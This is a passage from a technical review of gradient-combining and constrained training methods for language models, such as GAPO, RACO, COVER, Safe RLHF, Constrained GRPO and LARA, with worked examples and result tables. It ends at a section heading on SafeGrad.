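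The algorithm, CSTRL, estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and a new policy's estimated cost is 4, give or take 2. Its cost could be 6, so the algorithm can't use it yet. If more data narrow the uncertainty to 1, the highest plausible cost is 5 and the algorithm can use the policy. High estimates for uncertain rewards encourage exploration among the policies that meet the limit in this way.

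CSTRL measures how far each objective falls short of the best value any safe policy could achieve for it, multiplies each shortfall by the user's preference weight, and minimises a smoothed version of the largest result. A weighted sum of the objectives can't always pick out a particular compromise. If one safe policy earns rewards of (10, 0) and another earns (0, 10), choosing between them at random with different probabilities can give any average reward in between, including (5, 5). With equal weights, a weighted sum gives all of these mixtures the same score, whereas CSTRL's measure selects (5, 5). Li and colleagues prove that varying the preferences reaches every trade-off on the safe Pareto front.

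After T episodes, CSTRL's policy is within a constant times 1/√T of the best value of this measure. A second algorithm explores safely before anyone has stated a preference, and can then compute a policy for any preference without further interaction. The policy's error shrinks as 1/√T + 1/√K, where K is the number of planning iterations.

The algorithm can also work with less prior knowledge. If the developer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the algorithm can estimate them cautiously and still avoid all violations. If the developer knows neither, the algorithm must first search for a safe policy. It may break the limits during this search, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

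"Zero violation" here refers to expected costs, so a robot trained this way could still have accidents. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural network policies for tasks with a continuous range of situations, such as controlling the legged robots.

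## Do gradient rules help when language models are trained on conflicting goals?

Several recent methods apply gradient rules to language models. In their developers' own experiments, they beat simpler training, though sometimes by very little. But a broader study tested nine weighting algorithms, four of which work with gradients, and found that on some models accuracy fell with nearly all nine while easier objectives improved.

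These studies train models in two different ways. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or a fixed rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a label for the better answer. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

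−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from π₀. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Each objective has its own ranking of the pairs and so its own loss. If two objectives rank a pair oppositely, their gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions.

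### Rescaled gradients in reinforcement learning

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines MGDA with PPO. To correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients, GAPO first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, set to 1 or 2. It then uses the shortest weighted average of the rescaled gradients as the update. A small step improves each objective with positive weight in proportion to |g|ᵖ, where |g| is the length of its original gradient, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster.

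For the running pair, gA = (4, 0) and gB = (−1, 1), GAPO's update with p = 1 is (0.15, 0.35), which has the same direction as Nash-MTL's update. With p = 2 it is (0.08, 0.12), which has the same direction as PCGrad's. These matches hold for any two conflicting gradients, so with two objectives GAPO mostly applies known update directions to language model training.

To save memory, GAPO chooses the weights using only the gradients of the model's last layer, so it can miss conflicts in earlier layers. The proof that every objective improves doesn't cover this shortcut.

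Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, using the reward models from *Safe RLHF*. The table shows scores on test prompts from the dataset they trained on. Fast RL adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
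| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The two objectives conflict, since the model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. MGDA did about as well as Fast RL here and worse on a second dataset, so GAPO's advantage seems to come from the rescaling. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, which could inflate the results for every method in the table. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, GAPO with p = 1 still did well on both objectives, but p = 2 did much worse than p = 1.

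A variant called P-GAPO lets users set a preference weight for each objective. It scales every gradient to length 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. P-GAPO mostly beat a weighted sum of the rewards when the preferences were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but did slightly worse when they were lopsided (0.2 and 0.8). It has no protection against conflict, so in the running example a preference of 0.8 for A gives (0.66, 0.14), which raises B's loss. P-GAPO is a weighted sum with a correction for gradient length, so its success at fairly even preferences is more evidence that scale matters.

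Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, rank the objectives by priority. Their method, MMPO, trains a model to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages. It builds a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the gradient of the most important objective, and rewrites the summed gradient in terms of them. But the summed gradient already lies in the space these directions span, so the published formula returns it unchanged. In the running example, the sum stays at (3, 1), whereas removing gB's component along gA before summing would give (4, 1).

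A later step in MMPO does change the update, by limiting each coordinate to a range set by three reference gradients, which are computed with extra instructions in the model's prompt. Mao and colleagues compared MMPO with GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, and with GDPO, which puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. MMPO's answers were 94.1% complete, which they report as 10.5% above GRPO and 6.5% above GDPO. MMPO also smooths sparse rewards and corrects for biased user feedback, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the gradient.

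### RACO: limiting the correction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to DPO losses, replacing its plain average with one that uses the user's weights. They found that the correction could then move too far towards an objective the user cares little about, so their method, RACO, limits it. For weights wᵢ that add up to 1, each training step goes as follows.

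1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each objective's DPO loss on a batch of pairs.
2. Compute the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ.
3. Find the non-negative correction weights pᵢ, adding up to 1, that minimise G·g₀ + c|g₀||G|, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ and c is a setting between 0 and 1. This is CAGrad's own calculation.
4. Replace each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and wᵢ, and recompute G with these clipped weights.
5. Move the parameters a short distance against g₀ + c|g₀| G/|G|.

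In the running example, suppose a user gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8, and c is 0.4. The correction weights are 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, so RACO clips A's correction weight to 0.2. The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of step size.

| Rule | Update | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
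| CAGrad | (0.21, 1.04) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RACO | (0.05, 1.12) | 0.22 | 1.06 | 0.89 |

CAGrad improves objectives A and B equally, although the user cares four times as much about B. RACO also improves A, but most of its improvement is in B.

Clipping doesn't always change the update. If the user gives A a weight of 0.8 instead, the entire correction goes to B. RACO cuts B's correction weight from 1 to 0.2, but step 5 then rescales the correction to its original length, so the update is the same as CAGrad's. B's loss still rises, but at about 40% of its rate under the weighted sum.

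The first of Chen and colleagues' two theorems extends CAGrad's convergence guarantee to the clipped rule, with the user's weighted loss in place of the average loss. For smooth losses, c below 1 and a small enough step size, any point training settles at is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the weighted loss. Plain gradient descent on the weighted loss also tends towards such a point. The theorem therefore shows that the correction doesn't make training settle at a worse kind of point, but not that it leads to a better trade-off. Any advantage has to come from the path training takes or from which stationary point it reaches.

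The second theorem is that, with two objectives, a single step of RACO guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss as a step of unclipped CAGrad. The guaranteed fall is strictly larger when RACO's clipping changes the weights, both correction weights are positive and the gradients aren't parallel. In the table, the weighted total improves from 0.83 to 0.89.

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both good and short. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives favoured different summaries. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When one objective had much more weight, the weighted sum and AMoPO generally improved it at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO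 also had the best trade-off curve across five sets of weights, and again when the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the post.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B to be helpful and harmless. RACO again had the better trade-off curves, but the head-to-head comparisons were less clear. With GPT-5.1 as a judge instructed to put harmlessness first, RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79%. It was below 50% in six comparisons, all of which used the Qwen base model or the instruction-trained Gemma model and gave harmlessness at least half the weight. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO's answers in these cases were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

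Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference at equal weights. RACO also has an extra setting to tune, c. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for some models and 0.7 or 0.8 for others.

### Giving more weight to slower objectives

GAPO's rescaling discards information about how much each objective still has to improve. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) instead divides each objective's gradient by its loss. It runs MGDA on the rescaled gradients to get the weights, then applies these weights to the original gradients. Objectives with a higher ratio of loss to gradient length get more weight, because this ratio is a rough estimate of an objective's distance from its optimum.

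In an illustrative example, two losses share a minimum, but one is much steeper than the other. MGDA-Decoupled reached the minimum in 265 steps, MGDA with unit-length gradients took 319, and an equal-weight sum took 1,201. Plain MGDA stalled as soon as it had minimised the steeper loss.

MGDA-Decoupled computes its weights from one set of gradients and applies them to another, so it loses MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse. In the running example, if A's loss is twice B's, A's weight is 0.4. That is above the range that helps both objectives, so B's loss rises.

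Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method with DPO on four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best answers in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Training | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Equal-weight sum | 14.8 | −60.1 |
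| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat the equal-weight sum by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with the equal-weight sum, so these leads could be due to chance. Vári-Kakas and colleagues say the four objectives may rarely conflict, partly because their preference pairs come from the same pool of answers. They expect larger gains when objectives are more directly opposed.

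### Filtering the training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, published at the EACL conference in 2026, use PCGrad to select training data. They treat each of ten languages as an objective. In each round, the model writes four answers to every prompt and scores them itself, and its highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a DPO pair. From the second round on, CONGRAD filters these pairs:

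- It keeps a running average of each language's gradient from the previous round, in compressed form to save memory.
- It combines these averages with PCGrad to get one shared direction.
- It computes the gradient of every new pair and keeps the half that point most closely in the shared direction.

The next table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Each figure is the best of five rounds.

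| Data used | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 66.1% | 49.1% |
| All languages, all pairs | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Random half | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Half with the largest gap in self-assigned scores | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| Half chosen by CONGRAD | 72.6% | 68.6% |

CONGRAD beat training on all the data by 6 to 9 points, but it beat the simpler score filter by only 1 to 2 points. On Llama3-8B, it also beat training on all the data when tested in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in the training data, and general knowledge scores barely changed.

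Li and colleagues take the gain as evidence that languages interfere with each other. But the models trained on one language at a time did no better on average, even with ten times as many prompts in that language. CONGRAD may instead help by removing bad pairs, since a model's scores for its own answers are unreliable. CONGRAD and the score filter selected 214 of the same pairs, compared with 197 expected by chance. Li and colleagues didn't try a filter based on the plain sum of the languages' gradients, so we don't know how much PCGrad itself contributes.

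### Nine algorithms, and accuracy still fell

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine existing algorithms in online reinforcement learning. Five combine rewards: a fixed equal-weight sum, a Lagrangian method and three newer rules. The other four use gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. Lu and Jiang did not test PCGrad or CAGrad.

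In the main experiment, models solved maths problems from MATH-500 and received three rewards, each either 0 or 1:

- Accuracy, for a correct final answer.
- Clarity, for a marked final answer and visible steps.
- Conciseness, for an answer shorter than the average of all the model's training answers so far.

The conciseness reward keeps pushing for shorter answers, because the average falls as the answers get shorter.

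Lu and Jiang say that an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of its range while another objective improves. They trained three small models with each of the nine algorithms and with their own method, COVER. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the equal-weight sum on the newer Qwen3-1.7B. MGDA had the largest fall, losing 0.42 from its peak accuracy on one of the Qwen2.5 models.

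To check whether the instability of reinforcement learning could explain the falls, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| Equal-weight sum of all three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

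Training on all three objectives more than doubled the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may be the reason, since a model has less room to work through a problem in 113 tokens than in 505. Some of the fall may be a real trade-off, because a model that gives up accuracy for brevity can be moving from one Pareto optimal point to another. Such a move is also interference under Lu and Jiang's definition.

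Two larger models had the same problem. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Replacing the main training algorithm with GRPO made little difference, and interference still occurred in 21 of 30 runs.

Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between the objectives' gradients throughout training and found little conflict. The cosines were mostly positive or zero and moved closer to zero over time. PCGrad leaves gradients unchanged when they don't conflict, so it would probably have behaved much like the equal-weight sum. CAGrad's effect is harder to predict because it can change the update even without conflict.

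In theory, a small step against the sum of gradients that don't conflict can't make any objective worse. Several things could explain why accuracy fell anyway:

- Noise could hide real conflict, because random errors in two long gradients make them look closer to perpendicular.
- The steps may have been too long for the gradients to predict their effect.
- The model may have overfitted. Lu and Jiang trained on 60% of MATH-500, which is only 300 problems, and measured accuracy on different ones.

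### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang look for the cause in the model's answers. Suppose training takes a small step that raises the average of some combined score s, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best such step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηs), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average reward for objective m then changes by

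η · Cov(r_m, s) + terms of order η²

where the covariance is positive if answers with a higher reward r_m also tend to have a higher score. An objective therefore improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score and gets worse if the covariance is negative.

Their example has two possible answers to a prompt, one good and one bad for objective m. If p is the probability of the bad answer, the covariance is

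p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad)

Suppose the good answer is correct but long and unclear, while the bad answer is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness, the good answer scores 1/3 and the bad one 2/3. If both are equally likely, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is 0.25 × 1 × (−1/3) = −0.083. A step with η = 0.3 lowers accuracy from 50% to 47.5%, and after 30 such steps it is below 5%, even though the combined score rises throughout. Accuracy would improve only if its weight were more than half.

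The law is a version of the inner product test for conflicting gradients. If the policy can set the probability of each answer separately and training uses natural gradient steps, as TRPO and CPO do, the inner product of two objectives' gradients is the covariance of their rewards. Covariance takes much less computation to measure because it needs only the rewards of the sampled answers.

The law correctly predicted one decline. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended slightly lower than it started. But the law did not predict the larger declines. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts but still fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under the equal-weight sum. On XSum, a summarising task, the covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts, but the summaries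 shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law covering a single small step and not a whole training run.

Lu and Jiang have a separate theory of why the problem is worse in some models. It gives conditions under which training is guaranteed to raise the combined score, and these are easier to meet if the model already gives the best answer a high probability. Some of the quantities require too much computation for a large model, so they haven't confirmed that this explains the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5.

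### COVER and its limits

During training, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) tracks the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly the update raises or lowers each answer's probability. If the running average of this covariance is below a target, COVER increases the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. The weight works like a Lagrange multiplier that can only increase.

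On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER's highest covariance target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and cut the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, and COVER helped only when its target was 0.2 or more. The covariance never reached those targets, so COVER kept increasing the weight on accuracy, up to 74% of the total. A fixed high weight might have worked as well, but Lu and Jiang didn't report that comparison for MATH-500.

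On IFEval, holding the weights fixed at COVER's averages gave a lower score for following instructions than COVER itself (0.676 against 0.714) but a higher one for helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729).

COVER worked best when an objective declined slowly. On a programming task, it cut the fall in the share of working programs from 0.141 to 0.090, but again reduced conciseness somewhat. It didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where most of the decline happened before the weights had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a low target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy, and the target that had worked best on the smaller model made the fall larger. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective by making another worse and doesn't improve the overall trade-off.

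### Why the results differ

Most of the favourable results come from DPO, where the answers don't change during training. In RACO's summarising task, for example, the objectives conflict from the first step. In online training, the answers change as the model learns. If it starts giving very short answers, it produces few long, correct ones for the accuracy reward to reinforce, and changing how the gradients are combined can't bring those answers back.

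Online training can't be the whole explanation, because GAPO also trained online and improved both of its objectives. But it had two objectives instead of three, and neither reward always favoured shorter answers. The algorithms also differed. Lu and Jiang ran plain MGDA, which is biased towards short gradients, a problem that GAPO and MGDA-Decoupled were designed to correct. But they also ran Nash-MTL, which chooses the same direction as GAPO with p = 1 when two objectives conflict, and accuracy fell under it on both small Qwen2.5 models.

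How the studies measure success also matters. Lu and Jiang compare peak accuracy with accuracy at the end of a long run, but a developer could keep the version of the model that did best on validation data. Under the equal-weight sum, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 0.50, not far below the 0.535 that training on accuracy alone reached by the end, though the answers at that point were longer.

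All of these researchers were testing their own methods. Lu and Jiang used the nine algorithms as baselines for their method, COVER, although they also report where it failed.

The fairest test of a gradient rule is to compare it with a range of fixed weights. RACO passed such a test on summaries, against five sets of weights, but MGDA did not pass in Lu and Jiang's IFEval experiment. MGDA scored 1.000 for helpfulness, 0.959 for conciseness and 0.541 for following instructions, while fixed weights that favoured helpfulness scored 0.993, 0.957 and 0.612.

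## How are safety limits imposed when language models are trained?

GAPO and RACO treat harmlessness as an objective to trade off against helpfulness. Developers who instead want to keep harm within a limit have mostly used one of two methods. The first penalises harm and adjusts the weight of the penalty until average harm meets the limit, as primal-dual methods do for robots. The second removes from each update the part that would make the model less safe.

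### Safe RLHF: a learned price on harm

As far as Dai and colleagues know, their method, Safe RLHF, was the first to apply constrained reinforcement learning to chatbots trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and for harm, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness labels and 67% of the safety labels, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

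A reward model learns from these labels to score helpfulness, and a cost model learns from them to score harm. Training pushes the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. A model trained only on rankings would have no such zero point, so a limit on its scores would mean little.

PPO then raises the average reward while a multiplier λ charges for cost. After each update, λ changes as follows:

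ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit)

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

A model can meet a limit on its average score and still give harmful answers. If 90% of its answers score −4 and the other 10%, which are harmful, score +6, the average is −3, which is within the limit. The cost model also makes mistakes. It correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe, depending on the round.

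Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to 53.1% of their evaluation prompts, and reduced this to 2.5% after three rounds of training. Human judges also preferred the new model's answers, raising its Elo rating (a score based on pairwise comparisons) by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. But each round also added new human labels, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be credited to the multiplier alone.

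A better test of the multiplier is *Safe RLHF*'s comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than Safe RLHF. The comparison included no weights between 2 and 5, so a good fixed weight may exist in that range. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also take images as input.

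### Why GRPO interferes with the price

GRPO estimates advantages without a critic, from a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a safety limit is added by computing reward minus λ times cost for each answer and standardising the result, the division changes how strongly the cost is penalised.

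Suppose four answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0) and costs of (1, 0, 1, 0). The standard deviation of the combined score is ½√(1 + λ²), so the weights in the advantage are

2/√(1 + λ²) on reward and 2λ/√(1 + λ²) on cost.

Raising λ from 1 to 3 increases the weight on cost only from 1.41 to 1.90, but reduces the weight on reward from 1.41 to 0.63. The weight on cost stays below 2 however high λ goes. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from standardising reward and cost separately and then combining them.

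| Answer | Combined first, λ = 1 | Combined first, λ = 3 | Separate, λ = 1 | Separate, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and harmful | 0 | −0.63 | 0 | −2 |
| Useful and harmless | 1.41 | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| Useless and harmful | −1.41 | −1.26 | −2 | −4 |
| Useless and harmless | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 2 |

Within this group, the cost has three times the weight of the reward when λ is 3, as it should, but each group has its own divisor. If all four answers were useful and two were harmful, the reward would cancel out, and the weight on cost would be 2 whether λ was 3 or 0.01. A small λ can therefore have far too much effect in some groups, while a large λ has too little in others.

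Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and propose the separate version, which they call Constrained GRPO. They also scale the weights on reward and costs to add up to 1. Raising one weight still lowers the others, but by an amount that no longer depends on how the scores in a group vary.

Separate standardisation also changes how much each violation counts, because it divides the costs by their standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 is harmful, the standard deviation is 0.24, against 0.5 when half are harmful, so the rare violation gets about twice the weight. That may be welcome for safety, but this is no longer the original constrained problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge.

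They first tested both versions in a grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while rarely stepping on lava or running low on battery. The limit for each was 1%. Combining the objectives before standardising them drove both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising each objective separately let the rates rise towards 1%, which left the agent freer to pursue its goal.

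In a driving test, combining the scores before standardising them had the opposite effect and enforced a limit too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that processes camera images, with a target of 99% for each of three rules: causing no collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On difficult real scenes, the model stayed on the drivable area 78.9% of the time before this training, 88.7% after training on the combined score and 92.8% after separate standardisation, which was still below the target. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, was still competitive. Its overall driving score was lower than Constrained GRPO's on the real scenes (0.737 against 0.774) but higher on synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

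Girgis and colleagues also trained models with short answers to school maths problems as the objective and correctness as one of the limits. In Lu and Jiang's maths experiments, models' answers had become shorter but less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Answer length at 7B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 127 |
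| Constrained, combined first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 120 |
| Constrained, separate | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 257 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 | 328 |

With the combined score, the constrained method was less accurate than GDPO at two of the three sizes, so setting a limit was not enough by itself. With separate standardisation, it was more accurate than GDPO at all three, though its answers were longer at the two larger sizes. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separation to train robot policies, and its policies succeeded without collisions 8.25 percentage points more often than those of the strongest alternative.

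### A biased scorer moves the limit

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found the same flaw in GRPO and another in how training measures harm. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text under two limits: it should give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. An unmodified second model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal.

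In Han's design, the cancellation is more severe than in the four-answer example. On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of harm, and the penalty is λp. The total is 1 − (1 + λ)p, and dividing by its standard deviation completely removes the factor 1 + λ. In runs with standard GRPO, the harm multiplier λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 because the estimated harm stayed above the limit. The trained models gave harmful answers to 10.2% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for models trained without any limit.

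The other flaw, which would remain even if the multiplier worked perfectly, is that the method depends on the scorer's average being accurate. GRPO needs a scorer that ranks answers correctly, but the multiplier also compares the scorer's average with the limit. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier can only settle where the true rate equals the limit minus b. Han's scorer gave an average refusal probability of 18% on harmless prompts when the true rate was 2%. With a limit of 10%, the true rate would have had to be −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising, up to 3.0 in some runs. It pushed the model to refuse less when it already hardly refused, and so worked against the limit on harm.

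Han corrected the scorer by fitting a curve to a few hundred labelled training answers. The curve converts each raw score into a realistic probability without changing the order of the answers. The penalty and the comparison with the limit use the corrected score. The main reward still uses the raw score, because the curve has flat stretches that would give different answers the same reward.

To keep the multiplier's effect, Han tried Constrained GRPO and a simpler method that subtracts the group's average without dividing by anything. The table shows averages over three runs on 1,037 adversarial prompts.

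| Advantages | Limit | Final multiplier for harm | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | – | 8.9% |
| Standard GRPO | Corrected scores | 3.2 to 4.7 | 10.2% |
| Undivided | None | – | 13.1% |
| Undivided | Raw scores | 2.96 | 11.9% |
| Undivided | Corrected scores | 2.48 | 6.1% |
| Separately standardised | Raw scores | 2.10 | 7.6% |
| Separately standardised | Corrected scores | 1.92 | 4.8% |

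Both repairs were necessary, since neither a working multiplier with raw scores nor corrected scores with standard GRPO came close to 4.8%. Refusals also rose, from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 harmless prompts that look risky. A written instruction to decline harmful requests, with no training, cut harm to 5.0% but made the model refuse 25% of these prompts.

Han then distorted the scores from a different, commercial scorer without changing their order. Raising every probability to the power 0.3, which turns 10% into 50%, drove both multipliers to their cap of 10 in all three runs. The cap then determined how safe the model became, and the limit had no effect. Cubing the probabilities, which turns 10% into 0.1%, drove the multipliers to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% with undistorted scores.

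Even a corrected limit applies only to the prompts used in training. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, the best method cut the share of harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above the 10% limit.

### Applying the limit when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply the price when it answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call their version LARA. It starts from the problem that Safe RLHF solves, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by

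exp((reward − λ × cost)/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Only λ remains to be found. Raising it never increases this policy's average cost, so a simple search over a small set of prompts can find the lowest price that meets the limit.

Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1 or a safe one with reward 1 and cost 0, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the formula makes the harmful answer 73% likely. With λ = 1 it is 50% likely, and with λ = 3.2 it is 10% likely. A developer who limits the average cost to 0.1 would therefore set λ to 3.2.

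At inference, the model can write several complete answers to each prompt and return the one whose reward minus λ times its cost is highest. The table shows the results when Llama-3.2-3B wrote 20 answers per prompt.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
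| −5.0 | None works | – |

λ rises sharply as the limit approaches the lowest cost achievable by choosing among the model's own answers. The average cost ended slightly below each limit, perhaps because picking the best of 20 answers only approximates sampling from the reweighted probabilities. LARA can also steer a model word by word, but it then has to score unfinished answers, and the link between λ and the limit is only a heuristic.

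Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the tests. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, using LARA's λ to choose among complete answers had the best balance. LARA avoids retraining but needs more computation for each reply, since the model writes many answers and returns one.

The evidence for LARA's safety benefit depends on the evaluator. Separate reward and cost models showed a clear effect of λ, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost the same whether λ was zero, LARA's value or higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for the benefit comes from cost models much like the one LARA optimises.

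### Projection to protect what a model has learned

The other approach comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store some examples from each task. Their method, GEM, uses these to compute a gradient gₖ for every earlier task k. If the new task's gradient g conflicts with any of them, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector g̃ that conflicts with none:

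minimise |g̃ − g|² subject to gₖ·g̃ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

With one earlier task, GEM's update is the basic projection. With several, GEM imposes all the conditions at once, as UPGrad does. Like CPO, it projects on one side only, since it never changes the old tasks' gradients to help the new one. The calculation has one unknown per earlier task, regardless of the network's size.

The guarantee depends on the steps being short enough for the gradients to predict their effect, and on the stored examples representing the old tasks well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through each task's data, GEM's average accuracy was 86%, against 53% for an ordinary network trained on the same sequence. With five passes per task, GEM reached 89%, but accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 2 points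 since the network learned them, compared with 40 points for the ordinary network. On small photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 49% with 200 stored examples to 65% with 5,120.

Computing a gradient for every old task is slow, so A-GEM (averaged GEM, 2018) computes one gradient on a random sample of stored examples from all the old tasks. If the new task's gradient conflicts with this one, A-GEM projects out the conflicting part. This is much faster but protects the old tasks only on average. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (−1, 1) and (3, 1), with an average of (1, 1). The new gradient (4, 0) doesn't conflict with the average, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged and the first task gets worse. GEM would use (2, 2), which harms neither task.

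### SafeGrad: removing the part that opposes safety

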